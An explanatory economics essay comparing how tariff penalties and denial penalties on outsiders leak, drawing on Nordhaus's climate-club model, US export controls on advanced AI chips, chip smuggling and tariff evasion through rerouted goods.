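# Smuggled AI chips and rerouted goods: which penalty on outsiders leaks more, denial or tariffs

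## Two ways to penalize countries that stay outside a club

In the economics of international agreements, a club is a group of states that share a benefit or a rule and penalize states that do not join. Members can impose a tariff penalty, which is an extra tax on imports from outsiders, or a denial penalty, which is a refusal to sell outsiders something they need. Both penalties leak, because some of the outsiders' goods reach the club's customers without the extra tax, and some of the withheld goods reach the buyers that members meant to shut out. The size of the leak matters because outsiders have little reason to join if they can avoid the penalty.

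Most of the available evidence comes from the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and also puts special tariffs on Chinese goods. The United States imposes both policies on its own, for its own reasons, and neither offers China a club to join. They are therefore much better evidence of how the two penalties work in practice than of whether a penalty can bring a country into a club. The best starting point for that question is a model of climate policy.

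### Why a club needs a penalty

A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, because the climate responds to the whole world's emissions. It does better if it leaves the cuts to other countries, which economists call free-riding. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus blamed free-riding for the collapse of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for countries that stayed out.

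He began with a simple model of how bad the problem is. Let γ be the damage, in dollars, that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and let θᵢ be country i's share of world output. If damage falls on countries in proportion to their output, country i suffers only θᵢγ from each ton it emits. Acting alone, it will therefore choose a carbon price of

τᵢ = θᵢγ

A country with a tenth of the world's output prices carbon at a tenth of the global harm, γ. The average world price, weighted by each country's share of output, is therefore γ times the sum of the squared shares. That sum is about 0.12 for actual national economies, so countries acting alone would price carbon at roughly 12 percent of the efficient level.

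Voluntary coalitions barely improve on this. Nordhaus showed that when countries are identical, the only stable coalitions have two or three members. As a coalition grows, the carbon price that is best for its members as a group rises further above the price each would choose alone, and members become more tempted to quit and benefit from everyone else's emissions cuts.

Nordhaus proposes a penalty from outside climate policy. Club members agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, say $25 a ton, and charge the same percentage tariff on everything they import from nonmembers, regardless of its carbon content. He also considered the more familiar proposal of taxing imports by their carbon content, but found it complicated and weak. The United States exports less than 1 percent of the electricity it generates, so a carbon tax at other countries' borders would hardly affect its coal plants. The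 uniform tariff is meant instead to make staying out expensive.

One of his examples shows how this changes a country's choice. Suppose the carbon price is $25, every other high-income country has joined, and the United States is deciding. If it joins, it spends $11.9 billion a year on cutting emissions and avoids $10.7 billion of climate damage. If it stays out, it spends $0.3 billion and still avoids $7.3 billion, thanks to the others. A 4 percent tariff reverses the ranking:

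| Net benefit to the US, $ billion a year | US joins | US stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff increases the United States' gain from joining by $52.3 billion. Of that, $15.6 billion is the harm it avoids by not being a target, and the other $36.7 billion is what it gains as a member from charging the tariff to the countries still outside. A modest tariff pushes down the prices that foreign sellers receive, so the country that charges it can gain overall. Nordhaus emphasized this because most sanctions hurt the states that impose them, and those states grow tired of the harm.

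He then used a larger model, which divided the world into 15 regions, to test 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of only about 2 percent was enough for every region to join (his discussion of the economic gains gives 3 percent). At $50, a tariff of 5 percent or more secured over 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, the club mostly failed, and even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region. The cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, but the tariff bill for staying out does not. A small club also tends to stay small, because few countries charge the tariff and the penalty is therefore weak.

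These results depend on the assumptions that nonmembers do not retaliate and do not evade the tariff, both of which favor the club. Nordhaus proposed amending trade law to prohibit retaliation. His model has one composite good and a table of trade between regions, and members collect the full tariff on every import from a nonmember. He addresses evasion only indirectly, when he explains that he stopped at 10 percent because a higher rate would start to strain the trade and enforcement systems.

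As a rough guide, if a fifth of an outsider's exports escaped a 5 percent tariff at no cost, the outsider would pay an average tariff of 4 percent. That would still be enough at a carbon price of $25, where the club needs only 2 or 3 percent, but the club has no such margin at $50.

### Refusing to sell: US controls on AI chips

The other penalty, denial, requires a good that outsiders want badly and cannot easily get elsewhere. Advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, are such a good. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips in dispute.

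On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, announced limits on China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips. It cited the chips' military uses in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls work through export licenses, which sellers must get from the government before shipping a listed good and which officials can refuse. In *U.S. New Export Controls on China for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), the law firm Gibson Dunn called the controls "unilateral" and listed the movements that now needed a license, including exports to China, transfers from one holder to another inside China, and re-exports, which are shipments of a controlled good from one foreign country to another.

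BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. From November 17, sellers also needed a license to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the chips were going to an office or data center elsewhere. BIS still saw a need to clarify this in May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

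Nvidia meanwhile sold China the H20, a chip designed to stay within the limits. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the US restricted the chip. H100-equivalents express the computing power of any mix of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s that could perform as many 8-bit operations per second. The measure ignores other differences between chips, such as memory.

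On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a license too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders (NVIDIA, 2025). Washington lifted the restriction in July, but according to Epoch AI, China then restricted H20 imports.

That episode shows two ways in which denial differs from Nordhaus's tariff. First, denial costs the sender money, or at least costs its industry money. One of Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club is that members can penalize outsiders at little cost to themselves, and a refusal to sell may not meet that condition. Second, denial is a penalty only as long as the outsider wants the good, and a government that has decided to build up its own chip industry may be willing to do without it.

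Since then, US policy has moved partly from denying chips toward charging for them. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, says the easier treatment appears to apply to chips that first enter the United States and are subject to a 25 percent tariff there. President Trump had announced that approved buyers in China could have such chips if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. The export controls therefore now include a tariff, though this one taxes what the outsider buys.

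### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, was the US measure that came closest to a club design, but it never operated. It would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Companies from the 18 allies and partners in the top tier could have bought chips freely. The bottom tier consisted of China and the other arms-embargoed countries, which faced an effective ban, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. All other countries were in the middle tier.

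The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set a cap of 50,000 advanced chips for each country in the middle tier. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward the cap. A company that met US security standards could apply for its own allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years. A government could double its country's cap to 100,000 by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States.

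That last provision resembles a club because it offered outsiders better access in return for adopting a common policy. But it differs a lot from Nordhaus's design. The US government alone drew up the list of 18 countries, and those countries did not have to agree to penalize anybody. The reward for signing was a larger ration, whereas Nordhaus wanted countries to choose only between joining and staying out, because he thought graded penalties would lead them to different choices.

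The rule also had to address two weaknesses of any denial penalty. The first is that another supplier may step in. In the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the US claimed jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with certain American technology or equipment, whatever their destination. Such a claim lets a single state attempt a penalty that would otherwise need every major supplier to cooperate. The second weakness is that a favored buyer may pass the chips on. Before using the exemption for the top tier, a seller had to get the buyer's signed promise not to send the chips to any company based outside the favored countries without permission from BIS.

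None of this came into force in practice. Companies and allied governments protested, and on May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind it. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported that BIS also told its officials not to enforce the rule. The formal rescission came only on November 19, 2026, in a new rule mainly about Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide claim over foreign-made chips.

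### Which way each penalty points

In Nordhaus's grid of trade between members and nonmembers, a tariff applies only when a nonmember sells to a member. To make the sale, the exporter has to get the good past the member's customs officers, who can inspect it, ask for papers and hold it until somebody pays the tariff. Once the importer has paid, customs officers don't need to track where the good goes next.

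A denial penalty applies to exports. Customs officers at the club's border can stop a shipment addressed to a forbidden buyer, but smugglers send the chips to a permitted buyer in a permitted country. The chips leave lawfully, or appear to, and the violation happens later, when that buyer ships them on. By then they are in a place where the club's officers have no general right to search premises, yet the club has to keep enforcing the penalty there for as long as the chips are worth having.

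This is why US chip rules cover re-exports and transfers abroad as well as exports, and why proposals to strengthen them tend to involve tracking chips after export. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip crosses another border or changes owner. It also recommends software that owners abroad could use to prove that a chip is not in China.

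Tariffs are not necessarily the tighter penalty, because a tariff on one country's products depends on where they were made, and a customs officer can't see that by looking at them. An importer can avoid the tariff by passing off a Chinese product as Vietnamese, even if an officer inspects it. A uniform tariff on all outsiders, like Nordhaus's, gives importers fewer reasons to lie about origin. Both penalties therefore depend on facts about what happens abroad. The club's officers get a new chance to check a good's origin with every shipment, whereas denial depends on what happens to a good after the only inspection the club can count on.

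## What counts as a leak

A leak is any flow that escapes the penalty club members meant it to bear, whether or not anyone breaks the law. Evasion means escaping the penalty unlawfully, for example by declaring a false country of origin or a false buyer. Avoidance means escaping it lawfully, for example by moving a factory or renting chips abroad. Both happen under both penalties:

| | Tariff penalty | Denial penalty |
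|---|---|---|
| Lawful avoidance | A Chinese company opens a factory in Vietnam that turns Chinese parts into a new product | A Chinese company rents a small number of chips in a Malaysian data center |
| Unlawful evasion | An exporter puts "Made in Vietnam" labels on finished Chinese goods | A reseller names a Malaysian buyer on the export papers, then ships the chips on to China |

Prosecutors care only about the bottom row, but a club has to care about both rows because its penalty is supposed to make outsiders worse off. A company that moves its final assembly to Vietnam escapes the tariff on Chinese goods just as surely as one that prints false labels.

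US officials often treat tariff evasion and tariff avoidance as the same thing, although avoidance, in the usual sense of the word, is lawful. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) describes how Chinese goods reach American customers through more than 40 other countries and trading blocs. *White House Targets Trade Fraud With AI* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, quotes the White House's warning to "stop evading and avoiding the Trump tariffs through illegal transshipment".

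Estimates of the annual flow of rerouted goods depend heavily on the definition. The five that the White House collected range from about $40 billion to $303 billion. The lowest, from Goldman Sachs, covers only goods that pass through a third country on their way to the United States. The highest, from the supply-chain firm Altana, counts goods that move from one facility through a second to their final destination. The White House says this estimate may include goods that the second facility lawfully turned into something else.

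### Transshipment, rerouting and diversion

Transshipment means sending goods through a third country on the way to their destination. If a container of Chinese fans changes ships in Singapore and the importer declares them as Chinese in Los Angeles, the importer pays the full tariff and nothing leaks. Transshipment is unlawful only when someone misstates the origin or the destination.

Rerouting means sending a good made in a taxed country through a third country essentially unchanged. Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, in *Exports in Disguise?*, apply this definition to Vietnamese shipping records. They count a flow as rerouting when the same narrowly defined product enters a Vietnamese province from China and leaves that province for the United States within the same quarter. Requiring a single firm to handle both shipments would miss goods that one local company sells to another, and testing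 the country as a whole would include too much legitimate trade. Even the provincial test only flags suspicious flows, because a province might import Chinese chairs for its own homes and export chairs that it makes.

Marc Knapper, the US ambassador to Vietnam from 2022 to 2026, draws the legal line at false labels. He said that passing off a finished Chinese product as Vietnamese when it enters the United States is fraud, but that every country assembles things from its neighbors' parts (Ganglani, 2026, *Vietnam's $140 billion U.S. surplus isn't driven by illegal transshipment, says ex-ambassador*). The trade deal that the United States and Vietnam announced in July 2025 set a 20 percent tariff on ordinary Vietnamese exports and 40 percent on goods transshipped from China, but did not specify how officials would tell them apart. The deal has been unresolved since the US Supreme Court struck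 down most of President Trump's tariffs in February 2026.

Export-control officials call it diversion when a controlled good moves from its declared buyer or destination to a denied one. Rerouting goods involves lying about where they came from, while diverting chips involves lying about where they are going, though sometimes nobody lies at the start. For example, a Malaysian company can buy chips for its own use, sign truthful papers, and sell the chips to a Chinese company a year later.

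### Two meanings of trade deflection

Economists use the term "trade deflection" for two things, only one of which is a leak. Gabriel Felbermayr, Feodora Teti and Erdal Yalcin use it to mean importing a good through the country with the lowest tariff to avoid a higher one. Suppose Canada charged a 5 percent tariff on Chinese fans, the United States charged 25 percent, and fans crossed the border between them tariff-free. Chinese exporters would send their US-bound fans through Canada. Countries with free trade agreements prevent this with rules of origin, which determine the country a product counts as coming from. Under these rules, only fans made within the free trade area can cross tariff-free. A club would have the same problem if its members charged outsiders different tariffs.

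The other meaning comes from *Trade deflection and trade depression* (Bown and Crowley, 2007), which uses the term for taxed exports that move to other markets. In its example, the United States restricted steel imports in March 2002, and the European Union then restricted them too, arguing that Asian steel would now flood into Europe.

In their model, three countries trade a single good and country A puts a tariff on country B. B then sells less to A and more to C, while C sells more to A and less to B. The increase in B's sales to C is the deflection. It depends on the assumption that each extra unit costs more to make than the last. When B's firm loses sales in A, it produces less, so the next unit costs less to make and the firm can profitably sell more in C.

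Bown and Crowley then looked at Japanese exports of about 4,800 products to 37 countries between 1992 and 2001. They found that when the United States put an antidumping duty (an extra tariff on goods it considers unfairly cheap) on a Japanese product, Japan's exports of that product to the average third country rose by 5 to 7 percent.

Goods that an outsider sells elsewhere are not a leak, since they never reach the country that charges the tariff. They do soften the penalty, because the outsider loses less by staying out of the club. This problem is worse for a small club than for a large one.

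A third term, trade diversion, is different from both trade deflection and the diversion of chips. Viner (1950) developed it in *The Customs Union Issue* to describe what happens when some countries give each other better terms than they give outsiders. Say a Chinese fan costs an American importer $100 and a Mexican one $110. A 25 percent tariff on China alone raises the price of the Chinese fan to $125, so the importer switches to the Mexican one. Viner's concern was that the importer now buys from the less efficient producer. For a club, though, the penalty has worked as intended, because the Chinese company has lost the sale.

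One figure in the White House report shows why the distinction matters. For products where US imports from China fell in 2025 while imports from the rest of the world rose, the Commerce Department found that the Chinese imports had dropped by about $109 billion. The White House lists that number among its estimates of illegal transshipment, though it notes that some of the replacement was legitimate. The figure includes purchases that importers really did switch from Chinese fans to Mexican ones, so it counts some of the tariff's successes as leaks.

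### Four hard cases

Whether a flow counts as a leak depends on the penalty's purpose. Nordhaus's climate club charges its tariff to make staying out expensive. The US government justified its chip controls by pointing to military uses. It has defended its tariffs on China as a way to protect American workers and force Beijing to change its trade practices. A trader can comply with a rule and still defeat one of these purposes, or defeat one while serving another.

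When a Chinese-owned factory in Vietnam uses Chinese parts, US customs officers ask whether the work in Vietnam amounts to a "substantial transformation", meaning roughly that it turns the parts into a new and different product. If it does, the product is Vietnamese, whoever owns the factory. The White House uses a much broader category, "China-linked goods", for which Chinese parts, ownership or financing can all count as evidence. That category has no legal force so far, because the White House report did not change the rules of origin, as Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026) points out.

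Whether the factory defeats the tariff's purpose depends on what that purpose is. Suppose the factory's product sells for $100, of which $60 pays for Chinese parts, $30 for Vietnamese wages and other local costs, and $10 is the Chinese owner's profit. China used to earn the whole $100 and now earns $70. The product also escapes most of the tariff. The White House puts the average US tariff on Chinese exports near 50 percent, while Ganglani puts the current rate on many Vietnamese goods at 12.5 percent. If the aim is to penalize China for staying outside a club, the tariff still costs it $30 of business per unit, but most of the penalty has leaked. If the aim is to get factories out of China, the tariff has succeeded. If it is to bring jobs back to America, the move to Vietnam hasn't helped.

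Whether Chinese parts count as a leak can matter more than the amount of fraud. Iyoha and colleagues attribute 8.8 percent of the growth in Vietnam's exports to the United States between 2018 and 2021 to rerouting, and another 20.4 percent to growth in the Chinese content of its other exports.

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would have needed a license to buy them for a Malaysian subsidiary, because the license requirement covers companies with Chinese parents. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement is older than the AI Diffusion Rule and therefore survived BIS's decision not to enforce that rule. Renting is different because a Malaysian company can own the chips throughout, and the Chinese customer only uses them.

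Until recently, many data centers rented computing power to Chinese companies without a license. Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed one if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the threshold given by Morrison Foerster, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The same chips, doing the same work for the same customer, can therefore move from the top row of the table to the bottom one, possibly retroactively. Anyone who counted only illegal flows would see a sudden surge in leakage.

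In its press release, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to circumvent the existing restrictions, and to bring the rules for remote access into line with those for physical shipments. Treating rented computing as a leak seems right if the purpose of the controls is to deny computing power, since a model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on chips the company owns. But renting leaves the penalty with some force, because the provider can cut the customer off and the United States can put pressure on the provider, while a smuggled chip in Shenzhen is out of reach of both.

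In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that AFP summarized in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports...* (2025). They planned to use Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers to build AI models, then take the models home. No chip crossed a border. This also wasn't remote access, if that means using foreign chips over a network, because the engineers went to the chips in person.

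Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken a domestic law or regulation. It said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law and that the country's data centers could make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. So the report showed that the engineers had found an apparently practical way around the controls, but it did not show that anyone had committed an offense. Today's US rule would probably apply to such an operation if it were large enough, because the rule covers computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a Chinese company, however the customer connects.

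The trip defeated the controls' purpose about as much as renting from a desk in Beijing. As with the factory in Vietnam, a Chinese company moved part of its production to a country that the penalty did not cover and brought the benefit home. The club can at least inspect the factory's product when it arrives, whereas the Malaysian work produces a file that goes to China. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled some exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed that category when it rescinded the rule.

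A chip sold to China under license is not a leak, even though it may be as useful to its owner as a smuggled one. When BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips in January 2026, it reduced the penalty. Counting the licensed chips as leaks would mean blaming enforcement for a policy decision.

Chips exported under license can still leak later. BIS requires the buyer to screen its customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely, and the applicant to list remote users headquartered in China or several other countries. If the buyer rented time to a barred military laboratory, the controls would have leaked even though the chips stayed in place. Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to stay within the limits, is harder to classify. Its sales count as avoidance only if the US government meant to keep such chips out of China, and the government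 changed its mind about that twice in 2025.

### Three ways to measure a leak

Even people who agree on what a leak is can disagree about which penalty leaks more, because there are at least three reasonable ways to measure it. Let N be the amount that the outsider and the club would trade if there were no penalty, and let E be the amount that escapes the penalty. Let S be the outsider's total supply of whatever the penalty is supposed to take away, which is chips under denial and sales under a tariff. Then:

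- the share of the penalized flow that escapes is E / N
- the share of the outsider's supply that came through leaks is E / S
- the extra cost that the outsider still pays is, under denial, the price premium on the chips it gets. Under a tariff at rate t, it is (1 − e)t + er, where e is E / N and r is the cost of getting round the tariff, as a percentage of the goods' value.

In this invented example, an outsider facing no penalty would buy 100 chips a year from the club at $10,000 each. The club refuses to sell, so the outsider gets 20 chips from smugglers at $16,000 each and makes another 20 itself. Now suppose the club instead sells chips freely but puts a 25 percent tariff on the outsider's goods. The outsider still sends the club 100 crates a year. Of these, 40 enter with a false origin, which adds 10 percent to their cost, and the club collects the tariff on the other 60. The outsider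 sells 400 crates a year in total, including sales at home.

| | Denial | Tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the penalized flow that escapes | 20 of 100 chips: 20% | 40 of 100 crates: 40% |
| Share of the outsider's supply that came through leaks | 20 of 40 chips: 50% | 40 of 400 crates: 10% |
| Extra cost the outsider still pays | 60% on each smuggled chip | 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% = 19% on the average crate |

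The tariff leaks twice as much as denial by the first measure, but denial leaks five times as much as the tariff by the second. Denial does worse on the second measure partly because the ban works quite well. It stops 80 percent of sales, so smuggled chips are a large share of the few the outsider has. If a newspaper accurately reported that half of the outsider's advanced chips were smuggled, readers would conclude that the ban had failed.

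The third measure again favors denial, but both of its numbers need care. The 60 percent premium leaves out the 60 chips that the outsider goes without. The outsider would have bought these at the lawful price of $10,000 but won't pay the smuggler's $16,000, so it also loses up to $6,000 on each of them.

The 19 percent figure for the tariff is probably too high, because it assumes that the outsider's exporters bear the whole tariff. Iyoha and colleagues cite several studies that found the US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 were passed on almost completely to US prices, so Americans paid most of them and Chinese exporters suffered mainly by losing sales. That evidence also counts against Nordhaus's claim that club members can gain from charging the tariff.

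The right measure depends on what it is for. A customs service should judge its performance by the share that escapes. A government worried about the outsider's military computing should look at the share of supply, which shows how much a perfect ban would still take away (half of the chips in the example). For a club, the extra cost matters most, because an outsider weighs it against the cost of joining.

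For denial, the first measure is the hardest to calculate. Customs records show which goods importers paid tariffs on, but nobody records the chips that Chinese companies would have bought if the law had allowed it.

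## When getting round a penalty pays

Leakage depends largely on how profitable it is. A trader considering getting round a tariff or a ban weighs the gain against the cost of the detour and, if the detour is illegal, the risk of getting caught. This calculation is almost the same for both penalties. The big difference is that only a tariff limits the gain.

### The tariff saved against the cost of the detour

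Felbermayr, Teti and Yalcin, in *Rules of Origin and the Profitability of Trade Deflection* (2019), worked out when trade deflection, in their sense of the term, is profitable. Let t₁ be the tariff in the country where the exporter wants to sell, and t₂ the lower tariff in that country's free trade partner. If k₁ is the cost of shipping directly and k₂ the cost of shipping through the partner, all as shares of the goods' value, the detour pays when

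t₁ − t₂ > k₂ − k₁

Rerouting goods pays when the tariff saved exceeds the added transport cost. For the Chinese fans sent to the United States through Canada, the saving is 20 percent of their value, so exporters would take the detour unless the extra freight cost more than that.

The three economists applied this test to a global dataset of tariffs, comparing pairs of countries product by product. Within free trade agreements, deflection would have been unprofitable in 86 percent of comparisons, because the partners usually charged outsiders similar tariffs and freight used up much of what an exporter could save. Under one-way preferences, where a rich country lowers its tariffs for a poorer one without asking for similar cuts in return, the figure was 98 percent. Poorer countries tend to charge higher tariffs, so an exporter who shipped through one would often pay more in both tariffs and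 freight. The economists concluded that rules of origin for every product are hard to justify, since deflection would be unprofitable in most cases.

That is good news for a club whose members charge modest and similar tariffs. It is weak evidence about Chinese goods bound for the United States, because the tariff gap there is far larger than in ordinary tariff schedules. With US tariffs near 50 percent on Chinese exports and 12.5 percent on many Vietnamese ones, an exporter who passes off Chinese goods as Vietnamese saves about 37.5 percent of their value, which is more than it costs to send most products through Vietnam.

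Passing them off is illegal, though, so the exporter also has to think about getting caught. Take goods worth 100 that face a 25 percent tariff, and suppose the tariff passes fully into the price, so that they sell for 125 inside the club. An honest importer pays 100 for the goods and 25 in tariff, and breaks even. An evader pays 100 for the goods and 5 for the detour, and sells them for 125 if they get through. If customs officers seize them, the evader loses the whole 105. With q as the chance of seizure, evasion pays when

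(1 − q) × 125 > 105

which means when q is below 16 percent.

The chance of seizure at which evasion stops paying is lower for smaller tariffs. With the same detour cost, it is 4.5 percent for a 10 percent tariff. At 5 percent, the detour costs as much as the tariff, so nobody gains even if customs officers check nothing. Most of the tariffs in Nordhaus's model are therefore barely worth evading, provided that evasion requires a costly detour. It is easier to profit from evasion when an exporter only has to change a label. For the Chinese goods passed off as Vietnamese, which would sell for 150 and cost 117.5 including the Vietnamese rate, the threshold is about 22 percent.

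All of these figures assume that a caught evader loses the goods. If officers instead release the goods once the importer has paid the tariff owed, getting caught costs the evader only the 5 spent on evasion, and evasion in the 25 percent example pays until the chance of detection reaches 80 percent. A fine equal to the tariff lowers that threshold to 40 percent. If punishment is weak, a tariff can therefore leak badly even when customs officers catch many evaders.

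### The smuggler's sum

A ban leaves no honest sale to compare with, so a chip smuggler only has to ask whether the venture makes money. Let c be the lawful price of the chips elsewhere, h the cost of handling them (freight, middlemen, false papers, bribes), P the gray-market price and F the punishment, expressed in money, for a smuggler who gets caught. With q again as the chance of seizure, smuggling pays when

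(1 − q)P − qF > c + h

and it stops paying when q reaches

q* = (P − c − h) / (P + F)

A server built around eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which are among the company's most advanced, costs about $0.55 million in the United States. Suppose handling costs another $0.2 million, so the smuggler risks $0.75 million, and a buyer in China pays $3 million. If we ignore punishment, smuggling stops paying only when the chance of seizure reaches 75 percent.

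The handling cost is a guess, but the result does not depend much on it. If handling cost $0.4 million, the threshold would still be 68 percent. Punishment has a larger effect. A fine equal to the selling price would cut the threshold to 37.5 percent for the server and to 8 percent for the goods under the 25 percent tariff. To make chip smuggling as easy to deter as the tariff evasion, with a threshold of 16 percent, the expected punishment for a caught smuggler would have to be equivalent to losing about $11 million per server. A long prison sentence might be that severe for the person who serves it, but only if the smuggler is somewhere the club's prosecutors can reach.

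### Why enforcement can raise the prize

The tariff example uses the same calculation with P set at 125, the price fixed by the tariff. Anyone can import the goods honestly and sell them for 125, so no buyer will pay an evader more. If customs officers get better at spotting false labels, evaders cannot raise their prices to cover the extra risk, so some stop evading the tariff.

A ban leaves the buyers it targets with no legal seller, so smugglers can charge more when smuggling becomes riskier. The price can keep rising until buyers find a substitute or go without.

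Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, analyzed this with illegal drugs as their main example. They assume that smugglers compete until the average one just breaks even, which turns the smuggler's condition into a formula for the price:

P = (c + h + qF) / (1 − q)

For the B300 server, with costs of $0.75 million and no punishment beyond seizure, the formula gives these prices:

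| Chance of seizure | Gray-market price | Profit on a server that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.75 million | 0 |
| 10% | $0.83 million | $0.08 million |
| 50% | $1.50 million | $0.75 million |
| 75% | $3.00 million | $2.25 million |

In this model, stricter enforcement leaves the average smuggler no worse off, because the price rises enough to cover the losses. Smugglers who escape capture earn more than before. Enforcement still reduces smuggling by making the good too expensive for some buyers.

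How much a crackdown reduces smuggling depends on how strongly buyers react to the price. Economists call this the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1 percent rise in price. Estimates for illegal drugs center on about minus one half, according to Becker and colleagues. At that elasticity, a crackdown that doubled the price would cut the quantity by about 29 percent but raise buyers' total spending by about 41 percent. It would draw money and people into smuggling even as the amount smuggled fell. If demand is elastic, meaning that the quantity falls by a larger percentage than the price rises, a crackdown reduces both the amount smuggled and total spending.

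Demand for banned chips probably becomes more elastic with time. A company midway through training a model may pay almost any price for one more server, but over a year or two it can redesign its software for Chinese chips. In *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, an article on a Taiwanese news site, Fang (方, 2026) cites a *Reuters* report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already moving their 2027 hardware budgets toward domestic alternatives.

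The assumption that smugglers break even looks doubtful for chips. If they did, a $3 million price would mean that they lose three out of every four servers, or face punishments that hurt about as much. A simpler explanation is that few people can get the servers, and those who do can charge far more than their costs. This fits what the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志) reported in *倒卖B300* about brokers in Shenzhen, the southern Chinese city at the center of the trade. A man whose company buys servers for Chinese clients told the magazine that orders through the better channels start at 128 servers, which would cost about $70 million even at the US price. The large profits go to transit companies outside China, and most individual brokers earn nothing.

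When supply is this limited, enforcement can raise the price by removing one of the few sources, even if no smuggler's costs change. In April 2026, Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported that a smuggling crackdown had dried up supply and that some servers had doubled in price to nearly $1 million. Demand was also soaring, so the crackdown doesn't explain the whole increase. By June the shortage had spread to old equipment. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported that servers with A100 chips, a five-year-old model, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000.

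Blocking one leak can also help smugglers by making chips cheaper outside the ban. After the US license rule of November 2026 restricted foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies, sellers offered thousands of B300s meant for those data centers, according to Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Fang reports that the hourly rent for a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, while rents in China rose by nearly 10 percent from the middle of November. Smugglers buy at the outside price and sell at the inside price, so the rule that shut off renting probably made smuggling more profitable.

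### What a higher tariff does to evasion

An importer who evades a tariff can gain no more than the tariff itself, so a government that raises the tariff also raises the possible gain from evasion. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, measured how much evasion grows when the tariff rises. They compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong, for 1,663 narrowly defined products. If everybody reported honestly, the two figures would match. Where Hong Kong's figure was larger, importers had probably hidden something from Chinese customs.

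Fisman and Wei found that evasion was about 3 percent higher for each additional percentage point of tax, counting both the tariff and the value-added tax that China charges on imports. Importers evaded tax largely by mislabeling heavily taxed products as similar ones with a lower tax. Fisman and Wei found only limited evidence that importers understated prices and, after accounting for mislabeling, no evidence that they understated quantities overall.

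In 1996, China's highest and lowest tax rates within each narrow category of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between the two countries' figures was 64 percent higher for the products with the highest rates. In 1997 China made its furniture taxes uniform, and that 64 percent difference shrank to about 3 percent. As in the deflection inequality, the reward for cheating depends on the difference between two rates, so a high rate offers much less reward when there is no lower rate next to it.

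According to NBER's summary of the research, *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2002), most of the evasion occurred at high rates, rising steeply above the median tax of 34 percent, and a tax increase might even reduce revenue. A rough calculation shows why. At a rate of 33 percent, one more point raises the tax on each declared dollar by about 3 percent but also reduces the declared amount by about 3 percent, so the government collects no more than before. US tariffs on China are above that threshold, but the threshold is based on Chinese customs data from the 1990s and might be quite different for American customs today.

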